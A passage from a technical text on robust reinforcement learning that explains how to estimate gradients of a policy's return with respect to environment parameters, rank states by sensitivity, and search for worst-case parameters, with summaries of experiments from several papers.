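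The formula is also too noisy to be practical without a correction. With σ = 0.01, single-sample estimates in the worked example have a standard deviation of about 129, although the simulation itself has no noise. Subtracting the nominal return J(π, c) from J(π, c + ξ) reduces the standard deviation to about 2.1 without changing the expected value. Each parameter's estimate still contains noise from the simultaneous changes to all the others. Ordinary finite differences are usually better for three or four parameters. Random directions become a better option when there are hundreds of parameters, such as a separate friction coefficient for every patch of ground.

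### Likelihood ratios for random transitions

When transitions are random and their probabilities are known, we can estimate the gradient from episodes run only at the current c. The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's transitions. If the policy does not see c, only the transitions depend on it. Writing G for the return of an episode, and assuming that the reward does not depend directly on c, we get

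dJ/dc = E[ G · Σ ∂ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, c)/∂c ].

Transitions that would become more likely at a higher c have positive terms in the sum. If episodes with many such transitions tend to have low returns, the gradient is negative.

The method suits discrete environments, where there is no path to differentiate. Chapman and colleagues used a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and c is the probability of slipping into a neighbouring cell. With c = 0.1, each slip adds 1/c = 10 to the sum, and each step without a slip adds −1/(1 − c) ≈ −1.11.

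The score-function estimator works badly when transitions are almost deterministic. If we add normal noise with standard deviation ν to the next state in the worked example, each term in the sum is s·ε/ν, where ε is the noise scaled to unit variance. At s = 1, the term has a standard deviation of 10 when ν = 0.1 and 100 when ν = 0.01. Without noise, there is no density to differentiate, so the method does not apply. Many robot simulators are deterministic once the action is fixed, so users would have to add noise to the physics first.

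### Where simulator gradients go wrong

Contact is the most common source of problems with these gradients. Suppose friction determines whether a box on a slope stays still or slides. A simulator can correctly differentiate the return in either case, but neither derivative includes the jump in return between them. If starting positions vary, raising the friction slightly stops a few more boxes from sliding, which changes the average return. The per-episode derivatives omit that change, so their average is a biased estimate of the gradient however many episodes we run.

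Early termination has the same effect. Suppose a walking robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for every step until it falls. It falls after 200 steps with a 3 kg torso and after 150 steps with a 4 kg torso. The number of steps changes only in whole units, so at almost every mass a tiny increase makes no difference and the derivative is zero. The average slope between these masses is −50 per kilogram. Finite differences recover this slope only if h is large enough to span several jumps.

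A derivative of zero can be locally correct but unhelpful. For example, floor friction has no effect on an episode in which the robot never touches the floor. Shu and colleagues launched their chain of masses at a wall at 60 different speeds. At 5 of them, the derivative was exactly zero because the chain did not reach the wall in time.

Simulators can avoid jumps by treating contact as a very stiff spring, but this replaces a discontinuity with a steep slope. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports that gradient errors in such simulators grow with the stiffness of the contact, the speed of the collision and the length of the time step. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) also describes gradients whose variance across contact events becomes large as the stiffness approaches realistic values. The 2025 paper proposes leaving the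 simulated physics unchanged and adding artificial contact forces only when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient can give an optimiser a useful direction where the true derivative is zero. An adversary can also use it to search, but the gradient's magnitude no longer measures how much the parameter affects the outcome.

Long episodes cause a different problem, because the recursion multiplies the sensitivity by a new factor at every step and the sensitivity explodes if the factors stay above 1. In the worked example, dsₜ/dc equals t·mᵗ⁻¹ from s = 1, which at m = 1.1 is about 1.25 million after 100 steps. The explosion in that example reflects a real instability. In a chaotic system, individual episodes can have enormous derivatives of both signs while the average return changes gently with c, so the gradient is correct for each episode but almost useless for the average. Shu and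 colleagues saw sensitivity build up when their chain bounced repeatedly between two walls. Among launches that differed by a millionth, the spread of the gradients grew roughly seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. It did not grow with one wall and a single bounce.

Rounding error can make a gradient inaccurate well before the gradient explodes. In another of their tests, again with spring stiffnesses as the parameters, they computed the same gradient in single and double precision. The cosine similarity between the two results was 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320, although the objective differed by only about 0.02%. The error was not apparent from the gradient's size. Recomputing a few gradients in double precision is therefore a quick way to test how long an episode can be before its gradient becomes unreliable.

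### What experiments on policy gradients found

The best-known study of these failures, *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), concerns the gradient with respect to a policy's parameters. It compares two estimators of this gradient for policies that add normal noise to their actions. The first-order estimator differentiates through the simulator. The zeroth-order estimator uses only returns and the known distribution of the action noise, much like the likelihood ratio above.

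They proved that the zeroth-order estimator is unbiased even when the dynamics or costs jump, if the policy is smooth and neither the dynamics nor the costs grow too fast. Their proof for the first-order estimator requires continuous dynamics with bounded slopes, and smooth costs. They also bounded the variance of the zeroth-order estimator when returns and the policy's derivatives are bounded. This bound grows with episode length and the number of action dimensions, but does not depend on how steep the dynamics are.

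The first-order estimator can fail when the return is a step function. Suppose the return is 1 if a parameter plus zero-mean Gaussian noise is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Every sample has a derivative of zero, so the estimate is zero with no variance. But the expected return rises with the parameter, and its slope at the threshold is 0.40 divided by the noise's standard deviation.

Replacing the step with a steep but continuous function removes the bias in theory, but often not in practice. Suppose a derivative is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 1, but a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. The estimate is then 0 with no sample variance, so it looks precise but is wrong. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

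In their experiments, which estimator worked better depended on the physics. When one block had to push another to a target, the first-order estimator did better with a soft contact spring and worse with one 100 times as stiff. When a paddle had to bounce balls to a target, the policy trained with the first-order estimator still missed many balls, whereas the one trained with the zeroth-order estimator learned to return them. With a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, the first-order estimator's variance rose above the zeroth-order estimator's as the episodes got longer. They proposed mixing the two estimators, with less weight on the first-order one when the two disagree.

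A follow-up suggests that bias may matter less in common robot tasks than these examples imply. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reran the earlier tests and confirmed that jumps can make a mixture based on variance alone fail. It also found that the 2022 mixing method needed a threshold tuned to each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. Its replacement, a statistical test that switches to the zeroth-order estimator when the return looks too jagged, worked with a single setting. The paper attributed the trouble in the stiff pushing task to variance, not bias.

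They then trained two simulated robots, a four-legged one with contacts 10 times stiffer than usual and a hopping one with contacts 50 times stiffer. They weighted each estimator by the inverse of its variance, separately for every time step and action dimension, without testing for jumps. If the zeroth-order variance is 9 and the first-order variance is 1, for example, the first-order estimate gets 90% of the weight. This weighting gave the best results on both robots. The 2022 method did no better than ordinary variance weighting, even after tuning.

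Much of this also applies to environment parameters. The recursions for the derivatives with respect to c and to a policy's parameters multiply by the same factor at each step and differ only in the term they add, so stiffness and chaos inflate both derivatives. Averaging per-episode derivatives misses jumps in both cases.

The guarantee for the zeroth-order estimator does not directly apply to environment parameters. It relies on noise that the policy adds to its own actions, and a robot's mass has no such noise. We can add noise to it, as the random-direction method does, but we then get the gradient of a smoothed return. A policy may have thousands of weights, which rules out finite differences, but c often has fewer than ten components, which weakens the case for simulator gradients. Neither study measured gradients with respect to mass or friction, so their rankings of estimators are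 only a rough guide here.

### Choosing a route

| Simulator or data | Route to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable and smooth, with short episodes | Forward mode through the simulator | Check that c is part of the differentiated computation |
| Differentiable, but with hard contacts, falls or long episodes | Finite differences | Make h large enough to span the jumps |
| Black box with up to about ten parameters | Finite differences | Use the same starting states and seeds on both sides |
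| Black box with hundreds of parameters | Random directions | Subtract the nominal return |
| Random transitions with known probabilities | Likelihood ratio | Avoid it when transitions are nearly deterministic |
| Recorded data from many known values of c | Critic with c as an input | Test its slopes as well as its values |

An adversary that needs a new gradient at every training step may have to use a critic for speed, even when the simulator would allow finite differences. It then makes sense to run finite differences occasionally, at a few values of c, and compare the signs and relative sizes of the derivatives with the critic's, after scaling each parameter by its plausible range. If the signs disagree by more than noise can explain, the critic's gradients are moving the parameters towards easier environments.

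## Ranking states by their sensitivity to the parameters

The gradient dJ/dc is an average over whole episodes, but to concentrate training on sensitive states, as Chapman and colleagues suggested, we need a score for each state. There are several reasonable scores, and they can rank the same states differently.

### Splitting the gradient over the visited states

The simplest score is dV/dc, the slope of the return from state s when c changes now and stays changed until the end of the episode. It includes the effect of the change on all later steps, so a harmless state can score highly because a dangerous one comes later. If a robot crosses a flat floor to reach a steep ramp, dV/dc for friction is large from the first step, although friction hardly matters before the ramp.

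The formula found earlier by differentiating the Bellman equation separates these effects. For a policy that does not see c, each step of it reads

dV/dc at s = u(s) + γ·(dV/dc at s′), with u(s) = ∂R/∂c + γ·(∂V/∂s′)·(∂f/∂c),

where f gives the next state s′. Expanding the last term until the end of the episode turns dV/dc into the sum of γᵗ·u(sₜ) over the visited states, and averaging over starting states gives dJ/dc. The quantity u(s) is the state's own contribution, the effect of changing c for one step at s and then restoring it.

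In the worked example with k = 0.5 and c = 1, the derivatives given earlier yield u(s) = −1.161·s². From s = 1, the first three states account for almost 99% of the total of −1.498:

| State | u(s) | Discount | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.161 | 1 | −1.161 | −1.161 |
| 0.5 | −0.290 | 0.9 | −0.261 | −1.423 |
| 0.25 | −0.073 | 0.81 | −0.059 | −1.481 |

The earlier table of this derivative started with contributions of 0 and −0.900 because it listed each loss at the step where the reward fell. The new table lists each loss at the step where the changed parameter caused it, which is usually more useful for deciding where to train.

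Srivastava (2026), in *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for random transitions and finitely many states and actions. For a policy that does not see c, it amounts to

dJ/dc = Σ w(s)·u(s),

where w(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ, and u(s) is an average over the actions and next states. A policy that sees c adds a term for the change in its action probabilities. Srivastava also trained a critic whose derivative estimates these one-step effects. The training data came from slightly perturbed parameters, but the estimate of later rewards always used the unperturbed ones. An ordinary critic Q(s, a, c), trained on whole episodes at different values of c, would give dV/dc instead.

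Srivastava used the theorem to place five relays in a simulated network with 271 users. The final costs were on average within 1.0% of those achieved by a method with full access to the model. Srivastava did not rank the network's nodes by sensitivity in this experiment.

In a grid world where c is the probability of slipping, u(s) is the value of slipping minus the value of moving as intended, including the immediate reward in both. Suppose that next to a cliff a slip is worth −100 and the intended move 5, while in an open cell they are worth 4.5 and 5. Then u(s) is −105 next to the cliff and −0.5 in the open cell. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives the general formula for a change in any single transition probability, which again weights each state by its discounted visits.

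The states' own contributions to dJ/dc can also cancel. If a heavier torso steadies a robot on landing (contributing +5) and slows it on a climb (contributing −5), dJ/dc is zero although both states are sensitive. To first order, an adversary that must keep one mass for the whole episode gains nothing from this pair, but one that can change the mass at every step can exploit both states. The right score therefore depends on which adversary the policy has to withstand.

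### Changes in actions and in failures

Another possible score is how much the policy's action changes with c. It needs no simulation, but it can be badly misleading. In the worked example, the policy a = −0.5s does not take c as an input, so every state scores zero, although the return depends strongly on c. The policy a = −c·s changes its action with c at a rate of −s, so it looks sensitive, but its return from s = 1 is −1 for every c because the change in action cancels the effect of c.

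Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, also points out that when observations are perturbed, a changed action is not necessarily worse, because states have no labelled correct action. Korkmaz therefore calls a direction of perturbation highly sensitive only if a small step along it greatly reduces the return and an equally large step in a random direction does not. This comparison is worth making for parameters too, since it shows whether a step along the gradient reduces the return more than a random step of the same size.

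A related quantity describes how the best policy would change as a parameter changes. In *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026) estimate the derivative of a locally optimal policy's weights with respect to a parameter of another agent's behaviour, and use it to adapt the policy to a changed opponent. In the worked example, the best gain is k = c, so the derivative of k with respect to c is 1. This derivative describes the policy as a whole, so it cannot rank states.

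If failure is the main concern, we can score a state by the change in its failure probability. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of −1 on failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The expected undiscounted return is then minus the probability of failure, so the same methods apply. But a single episode's return is a step function of the parameters, so we can't differentiate through the simulator.

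Failure probabilities can separate states more sharply than returns do. In a variant of the worked example, the next state has added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the episode fails if |s| exceeds 2. Raising c from 1 to 1.2 then increases the probability of failing on the next step from 0.1% to 0.5% at s = 1, and from 1.8% to 9.0% at s = 1.9. The increase is about 22 times as large at s = 1.9 as at s = 1, whereas dV/dc in the original example is only 3.6 times as large.

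### Normalisation decides the ranking

At k = 0.5 and c = 1, the value is V = −1.290·s² and its derivative is dV/dc = −1.498·s². Ranking states by the size of the derivative puts those with large |s| first, with s = 3 nine times as sensitive as s = 1. Ranking by the relative change, (dV/dc)/V, leaves all states tied at 1.161 except s = 0, where it is undefined. A 0.01 increase in c therefore makes the return about 1.2% worse from any nonzero starting state.

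Relative change also depends on an arbitrary choice of reward offset. Adding a constant reward of 1 at every step raises every value by 1/(1 − γ) = 10. This greatly changes the relative scores, even though the policy's behaviour and dV/dc stay the same.

| s | dV/dc | V | Relative change | V with the constant reward | Relative change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.498 | −1.290 | 1.161 | 8.710 | −0.172 |
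| 2 | −5.994 | −5.161 | 1.161 | 4.839 | −1.239 |
| 3 | −13.486 | −11.613 | 1.161 | −1.613 | 8.361 |

The relative change becomes infinite near s = 2.78 because the new value crosses zero there, although nothing else about that state is special. Measuring the change in units of return is therefore a better default. Dividing it by a fixed amount, such as the difference in return between a good episode and a failed one, gives a percentage.

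With several parameters, we first scale each derivative by its parameter's plausible range, as before, and then combine the results into one score. For a box-shaped uncertainty set, the sum of their absolute values is the largest loss that the slopes predict. For an ellipse, the largest predicted loss is the square root of the sum of their squares. With the ranges used earlier for persistence and motor strength, the score at s = 1 is 0.375 for the box and 0.309 for the ellipse.

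### Important, rare and hopeless states

Much of the existing work on "critical" states is about how much the choice of action matters. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines them as states where acting randomly is much worse than acting optimally. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) looks for states where Q varies a lot between actions.

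A state can be important without being sensitive to the parameters, and vice versa. At s = 0 in the worked example, c has no effect, but the choice of action matters, because replacing the policy's action there with a random one between −1 and 1 lowers the return by 0.387 on average. When a jumping robot is in the air, by contrast, gravity determines where it lands and its motors have almost no influence on this. Extra practice in mid-air would be wasted, so the robot should practise the take-off instead.

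Sensitivity to sensor noise differs from sensitivity to c. For small errors of equal size, the immediate loss from a misread state is 0.581·|s| per unit of error, and the loss from a wrong c is 1.161·s². A misread state therefore causes more loss than a wrong c when |s| is below 0.5, and less when |s| is above 0.5.

Whether the score includes w(s) matters for rarely visited states. A state with u = −50 that the policy reaches once in a thousand episodes adds at most 0.05 to the size of dJ/dc, less than a state with u = −1 that it visits in every episode. With w(s), the score ranks states by their effect on the current average return; without it, the ranking reflects how much harm a parameter change would do once the policy reached each state. The visits are measured at the nominal parameters, though, and can change with c. In the worked example, the state halves at every step when c = 1 but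 stays at 1 forever when c = 1.5.

In an extreme case, the policy never visits the affected states. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers mechanisms that lose effectiveness without affecting the current task, because the policy never uses them. The policy's trajectories then look normal, so a ranking built from them would miss the problem, even though a later task may need those mechanisms.

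Sensitivity scores can also be high where the policy has already failed. As a robot falls, its mass and friction may strongly affect its remaining reward, but by then no action can prevent the fall. A practical filter is to drop states from which the policy almost always fails even in the nominal environment, and to look at the steps just before them. If the current policy is poor, this filter may drop states from which a better policy might still recover.

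### Using a ranking

The obvious use of the ranking is to start more training episodes in sensitive states, if the simulator allows it. This might help because, as *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) explains, an agent that begins from the usual start states may reach important states so rarely that it learns slowly.

The choice of starting states can matter. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a rod into a hole from three kinds of starting state: near the goal, with a stable grasp, and while reaching for the rod. Without the near-goal starts, success from the other two kinds was 0%. Removing the reaching starts made almost no difference. When the stable-grasp starts were removed, one of the three training runs collapsed, which lowered mean success from 96.0% to 63.8% on reaching starts and from 100% to 81.3%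 on near-goal starts. These kinds of start are stages of the task and were not chosen for their sensitivity to parameters, but the collapse is still a reason to add sensitive starts to the usual ones rather than replace them.

The parameters must also vary during this extra training, because practising in a sensitive state at the nominal c mostly teaches the policy to do well there at that value. Even with varied parameters, extra starts may have no effect on the final policy. In the worked example, the return from any state is s² times a quantity that depends only on c and k, so the best gain for starts at s = 1 is also the best for starts at s = 10. Extra starts can only help if different states need different changes to the policy, or if learning is too slow in some states.

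Chapman and colleagues also suggested a second use, in prioritised replay, but did not test it. Many algorithms store past transitions and train on samples of them. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of prioritised replay as favouring transitions with a large temporal-difference error, where the critic's prediction disagrees most with the reward and the next prediction. A sensitivity score could replace or supplement that error. But unlike prediction error, sensitivity does not necessarily shrink as the critic learns, so a state with a steep slope could keep its high priority even after the agent had learned all it could from the stored transitions. Mixing the two scores, or capping how often a transition is replayed, would limit this problem.

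Extra testing is the safest use of the ranking, because a bad ranking wastes simulations but does not damage the policy. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses critical states to direct a search for failures, though it learns them from human judgements. It argues that critical states should reflect the surroundings as well as the system's own choices.

### Checking a ranking

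A gradient describes tiny changes, so before relying on a ranking it makes sense to test it with changes of realistic size:

1. Save simulator states from ordinary episodes, and pick some from the top of the ranking, some from the bottom and some at random.
2. From each one, run the policy at the nominal parameters and at changed ones, with the same random seeds.
3. Subtract the returns and compare the losses between the groups.

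Keeping the changed parameters until the end of the episode tests dV/dc, while restoring them after one step tests u(s). In the worked example, moving c to 1.2 for the rest of the episode lowers the return by 0.499 from s = 1 and by 0.031 from s = 0.25. The gradient predicts drops of 0.300 and 0.019, so it underestimates both but ranks the two states correctly. A change lasting one step lowers the return from s = 1 by 0.279, compared with a predicted 0.232.

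The check must include low-ranked states, because a state can have a zero gradient and still lose a lot under a larger change, as the box on a slope does once friction falls far enough for it to slide. Testing only the top-ranked states would miss such a state. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier evaluations of critical states for ignoring these false negatives. For example, *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) altered the policy's action in the 30 top-ranked states of the game Pong and measured the fall in its win rate. This test can show that the chosen states matter, but it can't show whether the others matter too.

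Grushin and colleagues' method for random actions is a good model for ranking states by their sensitivity to parameters. They define a state's true criticality as the expected loss of reward when n random actions replace the policy's, and measure it by running many simulations from saved states. They then compare it with a score that takes little compute and is available while the agent is running. They use this comparison to calculate a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take while its expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen limit. In the game Beamrider, the 5% of states with the lowest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. Calibrating a parameter gradient against simulations in the same way would turn it into an estimate of the actual loss of reward.

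The discount factor γ also affects how long each simulation should run. If the average loss per step stays constant, stopping after h steps misses a fraction γʰ of the total discounted loss, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 44 steps to bring this fraction below 1%. Simulations must run longer to capture delayed failures.

A useful ranking should also improve on simpler ones. In the worked example, sorting states by their distance from zero gives the same order as dV/dc, so the gradient adds nothing to the ranking. In tasks with a fixed length, early states may score highly only because they have more reward left to lose. Comparing states with similar time remaining removes this effect.

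### The nearest experiments

An early test of a sensitivity ranking comes from Sui, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with a network that predicts the whole probability distribution of the return, and perturbed its input image or its weights. Their influence measure for a perturbation ω is

FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f,

where f is the expected return and G, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes with ω. Dividing by G makes the score independent of the units of ω.

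They scored every state in one episode of the game Breakout and compared a high-scoring state, at step 1355, with a low-scoring one, at step 1414. A small perturbation along the gradient changed the preferred action at step 1355, and the final score fell by 11%. At step 1414, the predicted returns changed by less than 0.004. The larger gradient at step 1355 had also made the perturbation larger, so they repeated the test with the same random noise in both states. The predicted returns changed by up to 1.6 at step 1355 and 0.2 at step 1414, and again the preferred action changed only at step 1355. In another run, with the discount factor raised to 1, a perturbation at step 461 ended the game early, but more than 300 steps later.

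This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from a few states in one game, and Sui and colleagues left changes to the environment's transitions for future work. Applying their measure to c would also create a problem. With only one parameter, a score that ignores units cannot distinguish a state where c has twice the effect from a state where c is recorded in units twice as large. If c shifts the mean of a normally distributed return without changing its spread, FI equals the variance of the return, no matter how steeply the mean changes with c. The ranking would then pick out the states with the most random returns.

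In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) also used targeted perturbations in training. Their attack, STAR, changes a robot's observations. A gradient gives the direction of each change, and a trained network determines which parts of the observation change most. They tested policies for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, over 20 episodes per attack.

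| Attack | Fall in reward, Aliengo | Fall in reward, ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| One gradient step | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| Best competing attack | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

STAR concentrated on body orientation and the front legs in a repeating pattern, possibly in step with the robot's gait. Its advantage over the best competitor was modest. On Aliengo, the difference in mean reward (0.622 against 0.674) was smaller than the standard deviation of either attack's results.

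Zhang and colleagues then trained the policies further under attack from STAR. Under the various attacks, Aliengo's median reward rose from 0.65–0.8 to above 0.83, and ANYmal's rose to above 1.0. They compared the retrained policies only with the originals, not with policies retrained against an untargeted attack, so the gain may come from adversarial training in general rather than from the targeting.

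The 2020 study of Q-variance gives more direct evidence that ranking states can help training. An agent that explored less in the states identified as critical learned faster in a toy problem and two standard tasks. But the study ranked states by how much the choice of action mattered, and it aimed to speed up learning rather than improve robustness.

No published experiment appears to have ranked states by a parameter gradient, trained more in the top-ranked ones and compared the result with ordinary training. A fair comparison would start the same number of extra training episodes from sensitive states, important states and randomly chosen states. It would vary the parameters in the same way in all three groups and measure each policy's worst-case return from the usual starting states.

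## Searching for the parameters that hurt a fixed policy most

Once a policy is trained and fixed, projected gradient descent can search for its worst-case return by moving the environment parameters c down the gradient dJ/dc while keeping them within the uncertainty set U.

### The algorithm

Scale the parameters by their plausible ranges first, as before. Then:

1. Pick a starting point c in U.
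2. Estimate the gradient g = dJ/dc at c.
3. Step towards lower return: c′ = c − η·g, where η is the step size.
4. If c′ lies outside U, replace it with the nearest point of U. This is the projection.
5. Estimate the return at the new point and keep a record of the lowest so far.
6. Go back to step 2, unless c hardly moved or the compute budget has run out.
7. Repeat from other starting points and keep the lowest return from any of them.
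8. Run the policy again at that point with new random seeds, and report the return from these runs.

The projection depends on the shape of U. For the earlier set, with half-widths of 0.05 for c and 0.4 for the motor strength b, suppose a step lands at c = 1.015 and b = 0.44. If U is a box, only b is out of range, so the projection moves b to 0.6 and leaves c unchanged. If U is a ball in scaled units, the projection moves the point straight towards the centre, to c = 1.010 and b = 0.609.

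The search stops when c barely moves, rather than when the gradient is small. The worst parameters often lie on the edge of U, where the gradient is still large and only the projection holds c in place, so a stopping rule based on a small gradient would never end the search there.

Step 8 uses fresh runs to remove the bias from picking the lowest of many noisy estimates, which is usually too low. If 20 candidates all have a true return of −1.200 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about −1.293 on average.

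### Getting stuck

In the worked example, take the policy with k = 1 and let c lie between 0.9 and 1.5. The return from s = 1 is −1/(1 − 0.9(c − 1)²). With η = 1, three starting points lead to three different answers:

| Start | After one step | After two steps | Return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.000 |
| 0.98 | 0.944 | 0.9 (projected from 0.843) | −1.009 |
| 1.20 | 1.5 (projected from 1.587) | 1.5 | −1.290 |

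A gradient search started at the obvious place, the nominal value c = 1, does not move, because the policy suits that value perfectly and the gradient there is zero. A search started at c = 0.98 lowers the return at every step but ends at the wrong edge of the range. That result would suggest that the policy loses less than 1% of its return over the whole range, when it loses 29% at c = 1.5.

A uniformly random start has a five in six chance of landing above 1 and finding the true worst case, so three random starts all miss it less than 0.5% of the time. In a harder problem where only 5% of U leads downhill to the worst point, it takes 59 random starts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, so agreement between ten starts is some evidence, but not proof, that they found the worst case. Because a single search can miss it, M2TD3 keeps several candidate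 parameter values during training.

### One step down the critic

The cheapest version of the search takes a single step, using the critic's gradient. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this on a car driving down a simulated four-lane highway. At each time step they moved the observation x a fixed distance ε in the direction that lowers the critic's value fastest:

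x′ = x − ε·∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖.

They then rearranged the simulator to match x′, so the surrounding cars actually changed position and speed. This attacks the state, not physical constants. The same formula would work for c if the critic took c as an input, but they did not test that.

Against an undefended policy, this attack did more damage than one that moved the cars to make the policy's preferred action less likely. This fits the earlier point that a changed action is not necessarily worse. The attack also did more damage than two methods that train a second network as the adversary when ε was small, but less when ε was large. Schott and colleagues suggest that when disturbances are small, a trained adversary's gains are hard to detect among the environment's noise, while larger disturbances let it learn attacks that do their damage many steps later.

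They also trained a policy with the attack, using 1 million ordinary steps in light traffic followed by 2 million under attack, and tested it in traffic twice as dense. With ε = 0.05, it drove at least as far before crashing as a policy trained in the dense traffic, averaged over five training runs. The better of the two trained-adversary methods drove clearly less far, about 2,000 metres. But the result depended heavily on ε, and they chose the best value based on performance in dense traffic, which isn't possible when preparing a policy for unknown conditions.

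### Attacks that aim at something other than the return

Estimating the return for every candidate takes many simulations, so some adversaries use a quicker substitute. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, attack physical parameters such as a robot's torso mass, but their adversary tries to change the next observation as much as possible. It picks the new value c′ that maximises

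(1 − λ)·‖o′ − o‖ + λ·‖c′ − c₋₁‖,

where o and o′ are the next observations under the current and new parameters, c₋₁ is the value before the last attack, and λ sets the balance. They added the second term because without it the parameters could jump back and forth between two points on the edge of the set.

In the method Yu and colleagues propose, how the adversary finds c′ depends on its access to the simulator. If it has a formula for the transitions, it uses projected gradient steps. If it can only try a step and then undo it, it samples several values and keeps the most harmful one. If it can't do that either, it picks values far from the recent ones. Their experiments used the sampling version with 20 candidates per attack, so they don't test the gradient version.

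A large change in the next observation can also improve the policy's return. In the worked example with k = 0.5, if c starts at 1 and can range from 0.2 to 1.2, the next state changes most at c = 0.2, where the return improves from −1.290 to −1.088. The lowest return, −1.789, occurs at c = 1.2. Maximising the change in the next observation therefore makes more sense for training a policy to recognise changed parameters than for finding its worst case.

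Yu and colleagues did use this kind of search for training. They changed one parameter to between 0.67 and 1.5 times its default, at most once every 40 steps and only when the policy's actions varied little. A policy with memory did best on three of four tasks. On the fourth, a walking robot, the policy with memory got worse as the torso got heavier, and a policy without memory did best. They compared the search with random parameter changes on two tasks, a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, and the search worked better on both.

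Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, perturb the environment only at the start of an episode. In the cooking game Overcooked, where one policy controls two cooks, their adversary makes up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion on an empty counter. They record ordinary games and use the gradient of the policy's action probabilities to estimate how much each change would lower the probability of the actions the policy took. Because the changes affect the observation independently, they can score each one separately and combine the highest-scoring ones, without iterative steps or projections.

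They also proposed a defence, boosted adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training can fail here because a policy that earns no reward in the altered kitchens has nothing to learn from. So they first train the policy by supervised learning to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original, and only then continue with reinforcement learning on a mixture of original and altered ones. These are the average scores over six kitchen layouts, for policies trained by playing both cooks:

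| Training | Original kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra steps | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, designed for small observation errors | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes alone took the ordinary policy from 374 to 46, so most of the damage can be done without a gradient. A stray onion hardly makes cooking harder, so the policy seems to fail because the kitchen looks unfamiliar, which is a different problem from a heavier torso or a slippery floor.

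The policies in the last two rows trained on the same distribution of kitchens, so the gain from 129 to 164 comes from the training procedure, not from a better choice of kitchens. In two of the six layouts, varied starting kitchens gave higher scores under attack (221 against 197, and 154 against 138). With standard errors of 11 to 15 on each score, these differences could be due to chance.

### Searching through a driving simulator

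*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz et al., 2022) provides the most direct comparison between gradients and other search methods, using self-driving cars. The attacked policy was a driving network trained to imitate an expert. The adversary controlled the steering and acceleration of one, two or four other cars over 80 time steps, so it had to choose 160 to 640 numbers. An attack succeeded if the tested car crashed while the others stayed on the road and did not hit each other. Each method had 180 seconds of computation for each of 240 scenarios. The last two columns show the average computing time a method needed to cause crashes in half of the scenarios.

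| Method | Scenarios with a crash | Seconds, one other car | Seconds, four other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient without the tested car's reaction | 82.5% | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Full gradient | 75.8% | 19.3 | 14.7 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | 68.3% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Random search | 66.7% | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Gradient-based search was no faster than random search with one other car, but more than twice as fast with four. The differences between the three gradient-free methods in the first column are too small to rank them.

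Surprisingly, the incomplete gradient did better than the full one. In the simulation the tested car always reacts to the others, but the first method leaves that reaction out when differentiating. This makes the gradient slightly wrong but cuts the average time per iteration from 3.27 seconds to 1.90. In the worked example, with k = 0.5 and c = 1, the same shortcut gives a slope of −2.111 instead of −1.498. The sign is still right, which is enough to pick an edge when there is only one parameter, but the error in size would make the shortcut a bad way to measure sensitivity.

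Gradient-based methods don't always outperform gradient-free ones. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) compared its generative model with two earlier attacks. The gradient-based STRIVE caused collisions in 22.7% of cases and took 610 seconds on average, while the gradient-free AdvSim caused them in 24.7% and took 338 seconds. The generative model caused them in 38.2% and took 172 seconds. STRIVE also searches the internal variables of a learned traffic model instead of the cars' controls, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients.

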